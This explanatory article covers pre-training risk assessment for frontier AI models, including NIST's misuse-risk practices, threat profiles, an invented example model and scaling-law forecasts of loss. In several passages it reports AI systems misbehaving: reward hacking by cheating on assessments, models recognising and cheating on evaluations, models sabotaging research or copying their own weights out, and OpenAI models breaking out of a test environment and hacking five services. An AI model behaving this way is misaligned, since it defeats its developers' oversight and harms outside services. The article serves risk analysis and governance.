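# Pre-training risk assessment for frontier AI models: forecasting dangerous capabilities and listing a model's risks before it is trained

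## What is a pre-training risk assessment, and why do it before training?

A pre-training risk assessment is a document that an AI developer writes before training a model, describing the risks the model could create and what to do about them. The developer tries to predict what the finished model will be able to do, works out who it could harm and how, and decides whether to go ahead and under what safeguards. The assessments are for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

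### How a frontier model is made

The assessment starts with the developer's plan for the model's size, training data and training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described 10^26 FLOP as an amount that perhaps no model had yet needed. Training compute is useful to an assessor because the developer knows it in advance, and models trained with more of it tend to have broader and deeper abilities.

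The next step is pre-training, the first, large training run, in which the model learns to predict data, typically the next word or piece of a word in a huge body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. A run can take several months, and developers commonly save a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, to see how training is going. So a working model exists well before the run ends.

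Post-training is the later tuning that turns this raw predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The model can also learn "reward hacking", which means earning the reward in a way its trainers did not intend, such as by cheating on an assessment (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have both traced recent misbehaviour partly to post-training. A growing share of progress also comes from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific review of that name. A forecast that stops at the end of pre-training therefore misses a growing share of what the finished model can do.

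Staff usually get the model before the public does, often as a coding or research assistant. The developer then releases it through an app, through an interface for other companies' software, or by publishing the weights. Developers now use different safeguards at different stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists containment in sandboxes (closed-off test environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during staff use, and protection against large-scale misuse after release.

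### Capability, hazard and risk

A capability is something a model can do, such as finding security flaws in software. A hazard is a source of possible harm, for instance that same skill within reach of a criminal who wants to shut down a hospital's network. Risk adds two quantities: how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. In its simplest form the sum is

expected harm = (likelihood of scenario 1 × its severity) + (likelihood of scenario 2 × its severity) + …

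Suppose one scenario has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in a year and would kill 10,000 people, while another has a 1-in-10 chance and would kill 100. Both have an expected toll of ten deaths a year, but few people would prepare for them the same way. An assessor should therefore write down likelihood and severity separately before multiplying them.

The same capability can carry very different risks, depending on who has access to the model and what people can already do without it. Restricting access, for example, makes misuse less likely without changing the model's abilities. Marginal risk is the risk of harm that access to a capability adds to what was attainable before, and Anderljung and colleagues would call a capability dangerous only if it adds significantly to that risk.

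A third ingredient is the model's own tendency to cause harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separates what a model can do from what it tends to do, its propensities. As a cautious shortcut, the paper proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. This shortcut is nearly necessary before training, because developers cannot yet test the model's propensities but have some hope of forecasting its capabilities.

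### What the assessment can still change

For Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, a developer's first line of defence is not to train a model that is both dangerous enough and misaligned enough to pose extreme risk. To anticipate this, the developer studies weaker models, either from earlier training runs or from small experiments that lead up to the new one. It tests them for dangerous capabilities and signs of misalignment, looks for unwanted traits that grow with scale, and tries to forecast how the planned model would do on the same tests. The developer uses the results in a "training risk assessment" and continues testing at regular intervals during the training run.

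If the results look bad, the developer can delay the run and find out why the problem arose in the weaker model. It can change the data, the architecture or the training tasks, provided that the change addresses the cause and doesn't merely improve the score on the test that revealed the problem. Or it can train a smaller model. Anderljung and colleagues, who described pre-training assessment the same year as a "nascent" practice, add two options that don't change the model's design. The developer can schedule more frequent tests during training, and it can make the start of the run conditional on safety and security milestones. They also suggest limiting the size of the step up from earlier models, for example to a maximum multiple of the compute used to train the largest model already known to be safe.

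All of these choices are easiest to make before training. A developer can leave some hazardous biology papers out of the training data, but once the model has learned from them, the developer has to suppress or remove what it learned, or train again. Similarly, security measures are of limited use once somebody has copied the weights.

"Pre-training" in "pre-training risk assessment" means before training, and developers now start training the same model more than once. A model may go through pre-training in the spring and a very large reinforcement-learning run in the autumn, and either can make it dangerous. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says it wants structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. It hopes to bring that documentation up to the standard of a safety case, the kind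 of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

Before pre-training, an assessor has only a plan and some related models to study, but every option is still open. Before the reinforcement-learning run, the developer can test the model itself, which gives far better evidence, but the weights already exist and could be stolen. A sensible developer would assess at both points. The later assessment cannot replace the earlier one, because by then the developer has already chosen the model's size and pre-training data.

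### Why not wait until the model exists?

Most safety testing has traditionally happened shortly before release. The best-known argument against relying on this is METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, contrasts them with ordinary products. Cars get crash tests and toys get choking tests before sale because the main danger is to the buyer. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, and METR describes three ways this can happen.

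- Thieves can take the weights, or the research secrets needed to build a similar model.
- Employees can misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons, with nobody outside knowing what it can do.
- The model can act on unintended goals, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company's computers, and this could begin during training.

A test just before release comes too late for any of these. METR compares the problem to research on dangerous pathogens and to nuclear technology, where strict security applies long before anyone uses the product.

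METR also discusses reversibility in a footnote. Taking a model off a company's public interface ends misuse through that interface, and stopping staff from using it ends internal misuse. But stopping a training run does not end the danger of theft, because the weights still exist. The developer could delete them, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest considering this for a model with severe risks that no safeguard can contain. However, deletion works only if no copy has left the company, and few companies would find it easy to delete their most valuable asset.

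When METR wrote in January 2025, harm before release was largely theoretical. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Fortune, 2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, concluded in a post that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). The breach shows that a check at release is not early enough. It doesn't show whether an assessment before training would have foreseen the breach, and better containment during testing might have been enough to prevent it.

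Assessing risks before training also gives developers more time to prepare. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks. Good tests are also slow and expensive to build. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp had a request for a harder cybersecurity test, said that doing it responsibly would mean buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 apiece. A developer that waits until the model is finished to decide which tests it needs will either release late or test badly. Safeguards take time to build too. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities, and it slowed the model's development until the right protections were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Slowing development was responsible given those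 results, but a forecast of the same risk months earlier would have let the company build the protections while the model was training.

A training run also gets harder to stop as money is spent on it, even for a developer that avoids the sunk-cost fallacy. Suppose a run costs $100 million, the finished model will earn $150 million, and the developer puts the expected harm at $60 million. Before the run, the expected net benefit is 150 − 100 − 60, or minus $10 million, so the developer should not train. Three quarters of the way through, only $25 million remains to be spent, and the expected net benefit of finishing is 150 − 25 − 60, or $65 million. The calculation now favours finishing, even though the risk hasn't changed. Promises to customers or investors make stopping harder still. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers not to commit to delivering a particular model by a certain date,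 and to have other useful projects ready to use the computers if a run stops.

METR's recommendations go beyond writing a document before training. It asks developers to forecast the capabilities of future models and to avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle, but its stated minimum is a test for dangerous capabilities before staff use a model widely. That test and strong security would achieve much of what acting early is meant to achieve, but only a pre-training assessment gives developers the chance to build a different model, or none.

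### How much support the idea has

In a survey reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), 48 of 51 experts (94.1%) agreed that "AGI labs should conduct a risk assessment before training powerful models." Of these, 40 strongly agreed and 8 somewhat agreed. Two experts somewhat disagreed and one strongly disagreed. The researchers had invited 92 experts to the survey, which ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023 and covered 50 practices. They used "AGI labs" to mean companies that aim to build AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks.

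That is high, but so was agreement with nearly every other practice on the list. The average was 85.2%, and assessment before deployment had even more support, with 50 in favour and nobody against. Support was lower when a statement involved a concrete duty to an outsider, with 40 of the 51 respondents agreeing that companies should register large training runs with a state body. Schuett and colleagues also looked for public information on whether companies carried out pre-training assessments and found none, although they found plenty about assessments before deployment.

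The survey's weak point is its sample. Twenty-five of the respondents worked at AI companies, and the researchers concede that their list of invitees probably leaned towards people they knew and people with a record in AI safety and governance. A reviewer for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, also warned in *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) that safety-minded respondents were over-represented, and cautioned against reading abstract agreement as a sign of what companies would do. Both faults inflate the numbers. Respondents did not have to say whether they would still agree if the assessment delayed a product by three months. The survey is decent evidence that specialists in this small field liked the idea in 2023, but it did not test whether the assessment works.

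### The objection that too little is known in advance

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that the assessment would contain anything useful. Anderljung and colleagues themselves wrote in 2023 that there was "no rigorous method for reliably determining" beforehand whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as models grow, but particular skills can appear suddenly, and a test on a small model then reveals little about a large one. Users also keep finding new abilities long after release. On this view, a pre-training assessment is a formally approved guess, and it could do harm if managers treat it as clearance. Shevlane and colleagues similarly warn against trusting test results too much.

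The usual reply is that a developer can plan for a range of outcomes without a single correct prediction. For example, it might expect the new model to be more helpful with biology lab work than a good textbook but less helpful than an experienced colleague. It can then prepare security and access controls for the upper end of that range, and write down which test results at which checkpoints would show that the model is ahead of the forecast, and what it will do in that case. Even a vague forecast can justify specific precautions, because overestimating the model only wastes some money on security, whereas underestimating it could let someone steal the weights.

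Developers can also change their plans during training. OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and it was using smaller runs and tests to check the models' behavior and the safeguards. This shows that a developer can hold back its largest run and collect evidence from smaller ones first, roughly as Shevlane and colleagues had proposed three years earlier. The pause followed the July breach, however, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI foresaw the risk.

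The reply has limits. A range that runs from harmless to catastrophic gives no guidance, and how narrow an honest range can be depends on how well anyone can forecast specific dangerous capabilities. The record of such forecasts is mixed. Updating during the run only works for dangers that somebody thought to test for. It also requires tests that the model does not recognise as tests, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to recognise when they are being evaluated. The reply seems to meet the objection for security and the testing schedule, where it is practical to prepare for the worst plausible case. It is much weaker on whether to train at all, because the worst plausible case would nearly always be a reason to stop, so the developer needs to know how likely that case is.

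## What are the steps of an assessment?

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gives the fullest official description of the steps. It is a draft set of voluntary guidelines, also known as AI 800-1, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A "dual-use foundation model" is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could also do serious harm, so the guidelines apply to frontier models. They cover only deliberate misuse, so a complete assessment needs other parts as well.

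NIST sets seven objectives, starting with identifying risks and ending with telling the public how the developer manages them. The work before training comes under Objectives 1 and 2, which contain five practices:

1. Forecast the model's capabilities (Practice 1.1).
2. Write threat profiles, which are descriptions of how someone might misuse the model (Practice 1.2).
3. Estimate the likelihood and impact of each one (Practice 1.3).
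4. Match the expected capabilities to safeguards (Practice 2.1).
5. Plan the staff, time and security that the safeguards need (Practice 2.2).

For each practice, NIST also lists the records a developer could keep to show what it did.

### An example model

This section uses an invented model as an example. Its developer plans to train it with 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as it used for the predecessor, which is already on the market. The training data will include extra biology and code. The developer wants the model to work as an agent for days at a time, running programs and taking other actions without a person approving each one. The weights will stay closed, so customers can use the model only through the developer's servers. Staff will use it before release.

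### Forecasting from proxy models

The developer starts by looking for proxy models, which are existing models that may have similar capabilities to the planned one. It studies them for evidence of what the planned model will do. The obvious proxy for the example model is its predecessor, though a rival company's newer model might be closer in ability.

NIST prefers proxies that are widely used and well studied. The developer collects evidence on how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards work. If even a much weaker model already poses a misuse risk, the developer should prioritize testing for that risk.

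The developer then has to judge how far the planned model will differ from its proxies. Formulas can forecast general performance from extra compute, but NIST warns that compute, data and model size have "an uncertain relationship to a model's capabilities and potential misuse risks." The developer should therefore estimate a range for each capability, and make it wider where the planned model differs more from the proxy or where the tests on the proxy were poor. The developer records the proxies, the capabilities that matter for misuse and the expected differences. If a range is wide enough that the model might need stronger safeguards, NIST suggests testing more often during development and planning for more safeguards.

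Proxies are least useful in the areas where the new model differs most from them. If the predecessor could work alone for only an hour, its misuse record is little help in predicting what criminals could do with an agent that works for days. NIST also defines proxies as deployed models, which makes sense for evidence about misuse because people outside the company need access to a model to misuse it. But an unreleased research model might provide better evidence about capabilities, and it would be odd for the developer to ignore one.

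### Threat profiles and risk estimates

Next, the developer writes the threat profiles. Each profile lists an actor, the chain of tasks the actor must complete, how the model could help with each task, and the resulting harm. One profile for the example model might describe a criminal gang that uses the model to find software flaws, break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom. A foreign government that uses the same skill for spying needs a separate profile, because its aims and resources differ.

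NIST recommends drawing on real data, case studies or expert opinion. The main decision is which cases to include. The developer records the list, why it thinks the coverage is adequate, and a plan for adding cases later. The reasons matter because if a case is missing from the list, nobody later estimates its likelihood or builds a safeguard against it.

The developer then estimates how likely the harm in each profile is and how bad it would be, in numbers or in words. NIST wants the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond that from tools the actor already has. Suppose gangs like the one in the profile successfully attack four hospitals a year with existing tools, and the developer expects six successful attacks a year once they can use the example model. The marginal risk is the two additional attacks a year multiplied by the harm of each. The developer should also consider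 how many such actors there are, what motivates them, and what stands in their way, such as a would-be bioterrorist's need for laboratory materials.

The record for this step includes an assessment of each profile. NIST also asks for a comparison between past predictions and the actual impact of the proxy models, "when and if relevant and accessible." This comparison deserves more prominence, because over several models it could show whether a developer's assessments are accurate. If the developer had predicted that few people would use the predecessor for fraud, but its abuse team then had to close thousands of accounts, it should raise its fraud estimate for the example model and work out why the earlier one was too low.

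Forecasts of rare catastrophes are harder to check. If nobody has built a weapon with the previous model's help, the developer may have overestimated the risk, the safeguards may have worked, or a one-in-a-thousand event may simply not have happened. So a developer should also write down predictions that it can check within months, such as a range for the model's score on a particular biology test at the end of pre-training. Comparisons with rivals' models are even harder to check, since companies rarely have access to each other's predictions.

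### Safeguards and resources

After estimating the risks, the developer decides which safeguards each expected capability requires. It weighs the safeguards' benefits against their drawbacks and considers how much risk it will tolerate. It then records the criteria it used and its argument, with evidence, that the safeguards will be adequate.

NIST's examples of safeguards include removing hazardous material from the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, detecting and blocking misuse, restricting and logging what staff do with the model, and releasing it in stages. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes much the same safeguards as already in use. Filtering the data has to come first. This is awkward for the developer of the example model, who is adding biology data on purpose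 and must decide which parts are too dangerous to keep.

In Practice 2.2, the developer turns the list of safeguards into a plan with people, money and dates. The plan covers physical and information security, research on safeguards that don't work well enough yet, tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Suppose staff will start using the example model five months after training begins, and a system to monitor their use will take seven months to build. The team has to start building it two months before training, or staff will have to wait to use the model. The developer records the safeguards it plans to use, given its technical limits and resources, and the concrete steps it will take if later tests suggest that they are inadequate.

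None of these five practices involves deciding whether to train the model. NIST asks for a plan for deciding whether to deploy it, but that decision comes much later. NIST's closest advice to a rule for stopping is in Objective 3, on unauthorised access. If a model's safety depends on secrecy, NIST advises developing it only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft, and adjusting or halting development if that risk rises. This would apply to the example model, because its developer relies on keeping the weights closed. For other dangers, the developer has to write its own conditions for stopping.

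### Comments on the drafts

NIST published the first draft of its misuse-risk guidelines in July 2024 and the second on 15 January 2025. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent comments on the first draft, according to *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the announcement of the second. NIST said it had responded by putting more emphasis on marginal risk, and had added appendices on cyber misuse, chemical and biological misuse, and ways of measuring risk.

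One complaint was that developers could not tell whether the guidelines applied to them. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, GovAI's comments on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models of the size NIST mentioned, few if any of which they thought posed serious risks. They suggested that the definition might include any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would easily include the example model. NIST kept its definition and set no compute threshold, but it did say that how developers apply the practices may vary with their size and resources.

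Schuett and colleagues also objected to deciding whether to deploy a model by comparing its estimated risk with a maximum acceptable risk. They wanted NIST to include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. The second draft partly does this, since Practice 2.1 ties safeguards to capabilities. But NIST lets each developer choose its own risk tolerance, so two companies with identical forecasts could make opposite decisions and both follow the guidelines.

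The order of the objectives also drew criticism. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) responded to the first draft by proposing to arrange them by the stages of a model's life, starting with a pre-training assessment. The second draft has a diagram that assigns the objectives to stages, though NIST stresses that developers should keep returning to all of them. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the extra detail on timing.

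The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, called the second draft "a marked improvement" but wanted NIST to tell developers explicitly to consult independent experts. A developer's employees have a strong interest in the outcome of an assessment. CDT added that the experts should include social scientists, who may know more than engineers about how criminals behave. Both suggestions seem right, particularly for threat profiles, where an outsider is more likely to notice a case the company has missed. CDT also asked NIST to explain the purpose of each record, because vague documents written for no particular reader tend not to be useful.

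NIST does not appear to have answered CDT or finished the guidelines. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists the guidelines as "processing consultation" from that date. The institute that wrote the draft later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and turned to guidance on measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on a draft about automated tests until 31 March 2026.

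In November, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on another draft, open until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence. Uplift is the extra help that people get from a model, so better ways to measure it should improve estimates of marginal risk. However, the unfinished draft of January 2025 still seems to be NIST's most detailed guidance for planning before a training run. Developers can use it as a checklist but are not required to.

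### Accidents, loss of control and social effects

NIST states that the guidelines leave out accidental harm, and CDT points out that they don't help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination either. For other risks, NIST refers developers to its general AI Risk Management Framework and a companion document on generative AI. Most of the five steps would work for these risks too. The main change would be to the threat profile, which assumes that somebody wants to cause harm.

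For accidents, the developer can replace the malicious actor with an ordinary user and a mistake. A customer might ask the example model to tidy up a database over a weekend and return to find the records deleted. The developer then estimates how often people will give the model such tasks, how often it will fail badly, and whether anyone would notice in time. Even a low failure rate can matter at scale. If customers give the model a million tasks a day and one in 100,000 goes badly wrong, there will be ten serious accidents a day.

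Loss of control needs a profile in which the model itself is the actor. NIST's definition of a dual-use model mentions evading human control, but NIST's guidelines deal only with people who misuse models. For the example model, the developer should list the systems the model could reach during training and staff use, what it could do there if it pursued unintended goals, and how anyone would detect and stop it. The likelihood of losing control is very hard to estimate before training, so it makes sense to use the cautious shortcut from Shevlane and colleagues and plan for a misaligned model. The breach by OpenAI's models in July 2026 is a good reason to include test environments in the list of systems.

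US agencies have begun to address this problem separately. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices from NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA for handling incidents while organisations train and test agents, especially agents with reduced safeguards. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report that covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as misuse. A developer could use this work to plan its response to incidents, but would still have to forecast which ones its model might cause.

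Wider social effects often have no single culprit or moment of harm. Thousands of employers might each reasonably decide to use the example model instead of hiring junior programmers, and after a few years there could be too few experienced programmers. For effects like this, the developer has to describe who gains, who loses and over what period, using evidence such as employment figures and surveys. The developer may have few safeguards to offer, since employers and governments control many remedies.

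### The assessment file

The developer can begin with a one-page outline and attach the detailed records to it. The page for the example model might look like this before anyone has made the estimates.

| Entry | The example model |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | 10^27 FLOP, ten times the predecessor; extra biology and code data; works for days as an agent; closed weights; staff use before release |
| Forecast ranges | Low, middle and high estimates for general ability, biology, cyberattacks and unattended work; main proxy: the predecessor |
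| List of risks | Misuse, theft of the weights, accidents, loss of control, effects on people and society; likelihood and severity for each |
| Safeguards needed by date | Before pre-training: data filtering, security for the weights. Before staff use: containment, logging, monitoring. Before release: refusal training, misuse detection, staged access. A calendar date and a responsible person for each |
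| Conditions for stopping | A checkpoint scores above the top of a forecast range; the risk of theft rises; a safeguard misses its date |
| Decision-maker | One named executive with the power to stop the run, and a named deputy |

The entry for a decision-maker goes beyond NIST's five practices, which don't require the developer to name anyone. Without a name, a worrying test result could circulate for weeks among people who each assume somebody else will act on it. The executive should preferably not be the person responsible for finishing the model on time. The developer should also date every version of the page and keep the original. Otherwise staff could widen a forecast range after seeing the results, which would make comparing the forecast with what happened worthless.

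## Can a model's general ability be predicted before training?

A developer can forecast quite precisely how well a planned model will predict text at the end of pre-training. The forecast comes from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. It is much harder to work out from that error what the finished model will be able to do. This has become harder still since 2024, when developers began to get large gains from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason at length before they answer.

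### Measuring prediction error

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to the actual next token, "chocolate" (a token is a word or part of one). The tester then takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 2.30 if the probability was 10%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and zero if it was 100%. The model's loss is the average of these values over every token in a test text.

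Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.80 means a perplexity of about 6, so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens. OpenAI's charts show "log-perplexity", which is another name for the loss.

### The formula, worked for the example model

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models, the largest with a little over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

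L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because some details of a text can't be predicted with certainty, such as the name a novelist will give the next character. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data.

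Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. Because the exponents a and b are small, returns diminish steeply. Doubling the model's size cuts the size term by about 21%, and doubling the data cuts the data term by about 18%.

To use the formula, the developer of the example model has to split its compute between model size and training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, compute is about 120 × N², which gives the following forecasts.

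| | Predecessor | Example model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Parameters (N) | 0.91 trillion | 2.9 trillion |
| Training tokens (D) | 18 trillion | 58 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.6900 | 1.6900 |
| Size term | 0.0349 | 0.0236 |
| Data term | 0.0795 | 0.0576 |
| Predicted loss | 1.804 | 1.771 |
| Perplexity | 6.08 | 5.88 |

So ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.033, or less than 2%.

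The constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. One of the DeepMind team's lead authors confirmed that the team's fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the exponents had made the errors worse. The new estimates are 1.8172 for E, 482.01 for A, 2085.43 for B, 0.3478 for a and 0.3658 for b. With these values, the formula gives a loss of 1.880 for the predecessor and 1.859 for the example model, a fall of only 0.021.

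The standard error on the new E is 0.03, which is larger than that fall, so the developer can be unsure of each model's loss. The developer can still have a fair idea of the change in loss, because E is the same for both models and cancels out in the subtraction.

The two sets of constants also disagree about how best to divide compute between model size and training data. Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a figure of about 1,875 tokens per parameter for the smallest LLaMA-3 model. If the example model used the same total compute but 200 tokens per parameter, the old constants would predict a slightly lower loss than at 20 (1.767), and the new ones a slightly higher loss (1.863). A real developer would avoid this problem by fitting the formula to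 small runs that use its own data and methods.

It would still be extrapolating a long way, because the example model has about 180 times as many parameters as the largest model behind Hoffmann and colleagues' fit. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised formula and compares errors inside the fitted range with errors far outside it. In one test, the original formula's error rose from 2.51 inside the range to 9.82 far outside it, while the revised formula's rose from 0.84 to 1.57. In another test, with fuller data, the two formulas did about equally well far outside the range. The choice of formula therefore matters most when a developer has few runs to fit it to.

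### Why a small fall in loss can matter so much

The fall of 0.033 is a 29% reduction in the part of the loss that training can reduce, from 0.114 to 0.081. The rest, more than nine tenths of the predecessor's loss, is unavoidable.

Loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, like the "of" that often follows "because". Suppose the whole improvement fell on one token in a hundred, such as those in the key step of a proof or the line of code that makes a program work. The loss on those tokens would fall by 3.3, equivalent to the probability of the right token rising from 3% to more than 80%. Real improvements are more spread out than this, but the average loss doesn't show how spread out they are.

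Small gains in reliability also make a large difference over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 13% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99%, its chance is 37%. The example model's developer wants it to work for days, which could mean thousands of steps. However, an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than these figures.

DeepMind's Chinchilla used about as much compute as the company's earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 7.16, against Gopher's 7.75. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that some of those articles may have leaked into Chinchilla's larger training set, which would artificially lower its perplexity. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better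 in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the classic demonstration that a company can forecast a frontier model's performance. OpenAI made two kinds of prediction about GPT-4 from models that used at most a thousandth of its compute.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data. It extrapolated from models trained in the same way with up to 10,000 times less compute, using a formula in which loss depends only on compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without looking at partial results, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

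OpenAI also used models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. OpenAI's report shows the results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

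A task called Hindsight Neglect broke the pattern. In it, a model must judge whether a bet was worth making when a good bet happened to lose or a bad one happened to win. Among smaller models, the larger ones had done worse, so extending the trend would have meant predicting a poor result for GPT-4, but it did very well.

This is good evidence that loss can be predicted from runs that use several powers of ten less compute. For the example model, a 10,000-fold difference would allow forecasts from runs of 10^23 FLOP, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the full run. The evidence on abilities is much weaker. The HumanEval method needs smaller models that already solve a problem at least occasionally, so it could not have been used on the hardest exercises. A developer worried about weapons cares most about tasks that small models never solve. OpenAI also made its loss prediction a little too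 late to count as pre-training assessment. It said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before large runs began, and hoped this would become "a common goal in the field."

### OpenAI's perplexity record

Three and a half years later, OpenAI disclosed much more. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most AI techniques merely use the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor on a huge amount of data. He therefore proposed perplexity as a shared measure for comparing developers and informing safety standards.

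The post puts GPT-3.5 at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. These losses are much lower than the example model's 1.77 mainly because OpenAI measures them on its own code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose.

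The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, though it came almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the switch to reasoning models. Pre-training started to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2's loss is far lower than GPT-5.2's, and an internal model's loss is lower still.

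An assessor in 2023 who knew GPT-5.2's exact loss in advance, and judged by that alone, would have expected another GPT-4 and missed nearly everything that made later models more useful and more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pre-training loss, but they scored 127 and 149 respectively on a general measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

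Forecasts that extend a trend over time can fail when the trend changes, as it did in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. An outsider who extended the first line would have been badly wrong within months.

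The scaling law may still have held, because OpenAI's chart shows loss against dates, and a scaling law relates loss to compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether the models followed their predicted curve. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) suggests the mundane explanation that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once, with plenty of spare compute to use. This is partly guesswork from public remarks, but if it is right, OpenAI's staff could have seen the drop coming, and forecasts should come from people who know the training plans.

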